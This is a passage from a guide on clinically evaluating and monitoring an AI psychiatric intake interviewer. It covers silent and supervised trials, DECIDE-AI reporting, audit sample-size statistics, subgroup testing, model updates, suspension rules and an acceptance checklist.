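The reference standard should be a SCID or MINI conducted by a trained clinician who has not seen the AI's output. The clinic should also record technical faults, missing answers, delays and patients the system cannot handle. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* calls for checks on different groups of patients and for safety tests with difficult inputs before clinicians use the results. In psychiatry, difficult inputs would include one-word answers, contradictions, a change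 of language and jokes about death.

There is no accepted procedure for this stage. A review of silent trials found wide variation in their methods and some measures with no clinical use, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The results can still be useful outside research. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that used its findings to prepare a formal safety case. But as *High Time for Pathology AI* notes, silent trials cannot show whether the AI saves time or changes clinicians' decisions, because nobody is using its output yet.

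### Supervised use and DECIDE-AI

Once clinicians can see the output, the clinic has to test them and the AI together. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends comparing clinicians' decisions, review time, further investigations and serious errors with and without the AI. The clinic should also measure the time between each urgent disclosure and the clinician's call. It can plant errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention.

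This stage is mainly meant to find out whether clinicians read the transcripts, alerts reach someone and patients understand what they have agreed to. It is too small to establish that serious harm is rare, because even if none of 50 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be almost 6%.

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of this kind. Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts, and it concentrates on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Among other things, it asks evaluators to report:

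- the condition, current practice, intended patients and users, and the system's place in the patient's care;
- how they recruited patients and clinicians, and how they trained the clinicians to use the system;
- the system's version, inputs and outputs, and any changes during the study;
- how closely clinicians followed the system and how often they disagreed with it;
- errors, malfunctions and harm to patients;
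- how easy the system was to use, and whether clinicians' use of it changed with experience.

DECIDE-AI sets no pass mark, so a complete report can still describe an unsafe system. But it gives clinics a good list of questions to ask a supplier. A supplier who reports only the AI's accuracy leaves out most of what a supervisor needs to know.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the clinic wants evidence that the AI misses no more than 1% of patients in urgent danger. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding no misses among *n* such patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 patients, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So if an audit finds no misses among 300 such patients, we can rule out only miss rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no misses, 3 divided by the number of such patients is a good approximation of this upper limit.

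Only patients who have the problem count as relevant cases. If one intake patient in ten has it, the clinic needs 3,000 intakes to find 300 cases. If even one case is missed, the clinic needs considerably more.

| Misses found | Relevant cases needed to keep the upper limit at 1% | Intakes needed if one in ten is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | About 630 | 6,300 |
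| 3 | About 775 | 7,750 |

Someone also has to identify the relevant cases without relying on the AI. At 75 minutes each, 3,000 structured interviews would take 3,750 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one clinician. The feasible audit described in the previous section, with 50 interviews a year, would include only about five relevant cases. Even if none of the five were missed, the true miss rate could still be 45%.

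A small audit can still detect a very bad system. If the AI missed 40% of relevant patients, an audit that included five of them would have a 92% chance of finding at least one miss. Clinics that use the same version can also pool their audits, and the supplier should provide evidence from larger samples. Testers can cheaply simulate 300 emergencies, but these test only the dangers they thought to include.

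Auditing a fixed percentage of cases does not guarantee a useful sample. In the Doctronic pilot, physicians are due to check about 10% of renewals after the first phase, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A 10% audit would cover 2,000 cases at a service with 20,000 patients but only 20 at one with 200.

### Why flagged and disputed cases are not enough

Suppose 50 of 1,000 new patients have had a hypomanic episode. The AI flags 60 patients for possible hypomania, and 30 of them have had one. A clinic that audits only those 60 will find 30 false alarms and may conclude that the AI flags too many patients. It will not find the 20 patients the AI missed, because they are among the 940 nobody has checked, a problem statisticians call verification bias.

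Adding cases where the clinician and the AI disagreed would help only a little, because both might accept a denial of mania like Ms Keller's.

A random sample of 100 of the 940 unflagged patients would include about two whom the AI missed. If the auditors find two, the clinic can estimate that the AI missed about 19 patients in all and found about 61% of those with past hypomania. The 61% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 93%. But the sample lets the auditors detect missed patients, which they could not do by auditing only the flagged cases.

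The auditors have to interview the patients in the random sample instead of just reading their transcripts, and should do so before seeing the AI's diagnosis. The clinic should also check records six and twelve months later for changed diagnoses, hospital admissions and manic episodes after antidepressant treatment.

### Age, sex, ethnicity and language

A system can perform well on average but poorly for a particular group. The clinic should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity, rather than overall accuracy, by age, sex, ethnicity and language. It should also compare how often unfinished interviews, missing topics, alerts and clinicians' corrections occur in each group.

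The clinic should audit a larger share of patients from small groups than from large ones, because a random sample would include too few of them. If the AI identifies 14 of 20 depressed patients over 65, its sensitivity in that group is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 88%. The clinic could not tell whether the system works worse for older people or the result is due to chance. When the clinic calculates overall figures, it should adjust for having sampled small groups more heavily.

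Simulated patients allow a more controlled test. The clinic can change one characteristic, such as the patient's age, keep the clinical facts the same and see whether the diagnosis changes. It should run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same case. This test will not detect problems that arise because real patients from different backgrounds describe distress differently.

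The AI needs separate tests in each language, with native speakers and a clinician who can read the transcripts. Until it passes the tests in a language, patients who prefer that language should have an ordinary assessment.

### After a model update

A supplier can replace the language model without changing anything on the clinician's screen, yet the effect on diagnosis can be large. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues) reports that positive predictive value on the same 106 written cases ranged from 53% to 78% depending on the model and instructions, although sensitivity hardly changed. PsyCIDRA's results also varied with the underlying model.

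Health law scholar Michelle Mello told TechTarget that suppliers may change a tool after a clinic adopts it, with less scrutiny than the tool first received. The contract should therefore specify the version, require notice of any change and let the clinic keep the old version until it has tested the new one. Shi and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation after any major change to the model, its instructions or the clinical workflow.

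Before accepting an update, the clinic should test the old and new versions on the same set of simulated patients and compare the results case by case. If each version diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, the new one may still have corrected ten old errors and introduced ten new ones. If one of the new errors is a missed emergency, the clinic should reject the update. The clinic should also keep some cases secret from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the system to pass.

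A revised question may need only this test and a clinician's approval, but a new language model should go through silent running again, then a short period of supervised use.

### Incident reports and suspension

Staff and patients should be able to report any event in which the AI caused or could have caused harm. Examples include a missed danger, an invented statement in a patient's notes, an alert that nobody answered, a diagnosis given directly to a patient, and serious distress during the interview. Each report should include the software version, the transcript, the clinician's response and the outcome. Utah requires Legion to report complaints and harm every month, along with the AI's decisions and its rate of agreement with physicians. A clinic may also have legal duties to notify the manufacturer or regulator.

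The clinic should write its suspension rules before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the system.

| What happens | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| An urgent disclosure produces no alert, or the alert reaches nobody | Close the AI interview and have clinicians check recent transcripts |
| The AI gives a patient a diagnosis or dangerous advice | Close the AI interview and contact the patient |
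| The supplier changes the model without notice | Restore the old version or close the system until the new one passes its tests |
| Random audits find two missed diagnoses among 50 relevant cases | Stop asynchronous sign-off and have a clinician interview every patient |
| One group has clearly worse results | Return that group to ordinary assessment |
| Clinicians fall behind with reviews or calls | Stop new AI interviews until they catch up |

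The rule to suspend after two missed diagnoses balances false alarms against delay. If the true miss rate were a tolerable 1%, an audit of 50 relevant cases would trigger a suspension about 9% of the time. At a miss rate of 10%, it would do so about 97% of the time. A clinic can do the same calculation for other limits, but it should not wait for a statistical threshold after a missed emergency.

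Any supervising clinician should be able to suspend the AI without a manager's permission. The clinic should restart it only after finding the cause of the problem, testing a correction and getting approval from the clinician responsible for the service. The clinic also needs enough staff to run intake without the AI. Otherwise, it will be under pressure to keep using a faulty system.

These rules rest mainly on judgement. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change and retire AI systems in routine care.

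### Acceptance checklist

The clinician responsible for the service should sign this list before the AI enters wider use. Any "no" should delay the launch.

1. The clinic has written down which patients may use the AI, what it may do and who makes the diagnosis.
2. A lawyer has confirmed that the arrangement is legal wherever the patients live.
3. The AI covered every required topic with simulated patients, or marked it "not asked".
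4. It raised an alert in all 300 simulated emergencies, including dangers other than suicide.
5. Silent running compared its diagnoses with independent structured interviews of the clinic's own patients.
6. The clinic has examined the results by age, sex, ethnicity and language, and has excluded any group for whom the AI is unsafe.
7. Clinicians saw the transcript before each appointment during supervised use, and they caught most planted errors.
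8. A named clinician and a deputy answer alerts whenever the AI interview is open.
9. Clinicians have enough time to question patients, and the clinic has capped their caseload.
10. Patients know that they are talking to an AI, who will read their answers and how to reach a person.
11. The audit includes a random sample of unflagged patients, and the auditors interview them.
12. The contract fixes the software version and requires notice before any change.
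13. Staff and patients know how to report an incident, and someone reviews each report promptly.
14. Any supervising clinician can suspend the AI, and the clinic can return to ordinary intake the same day.
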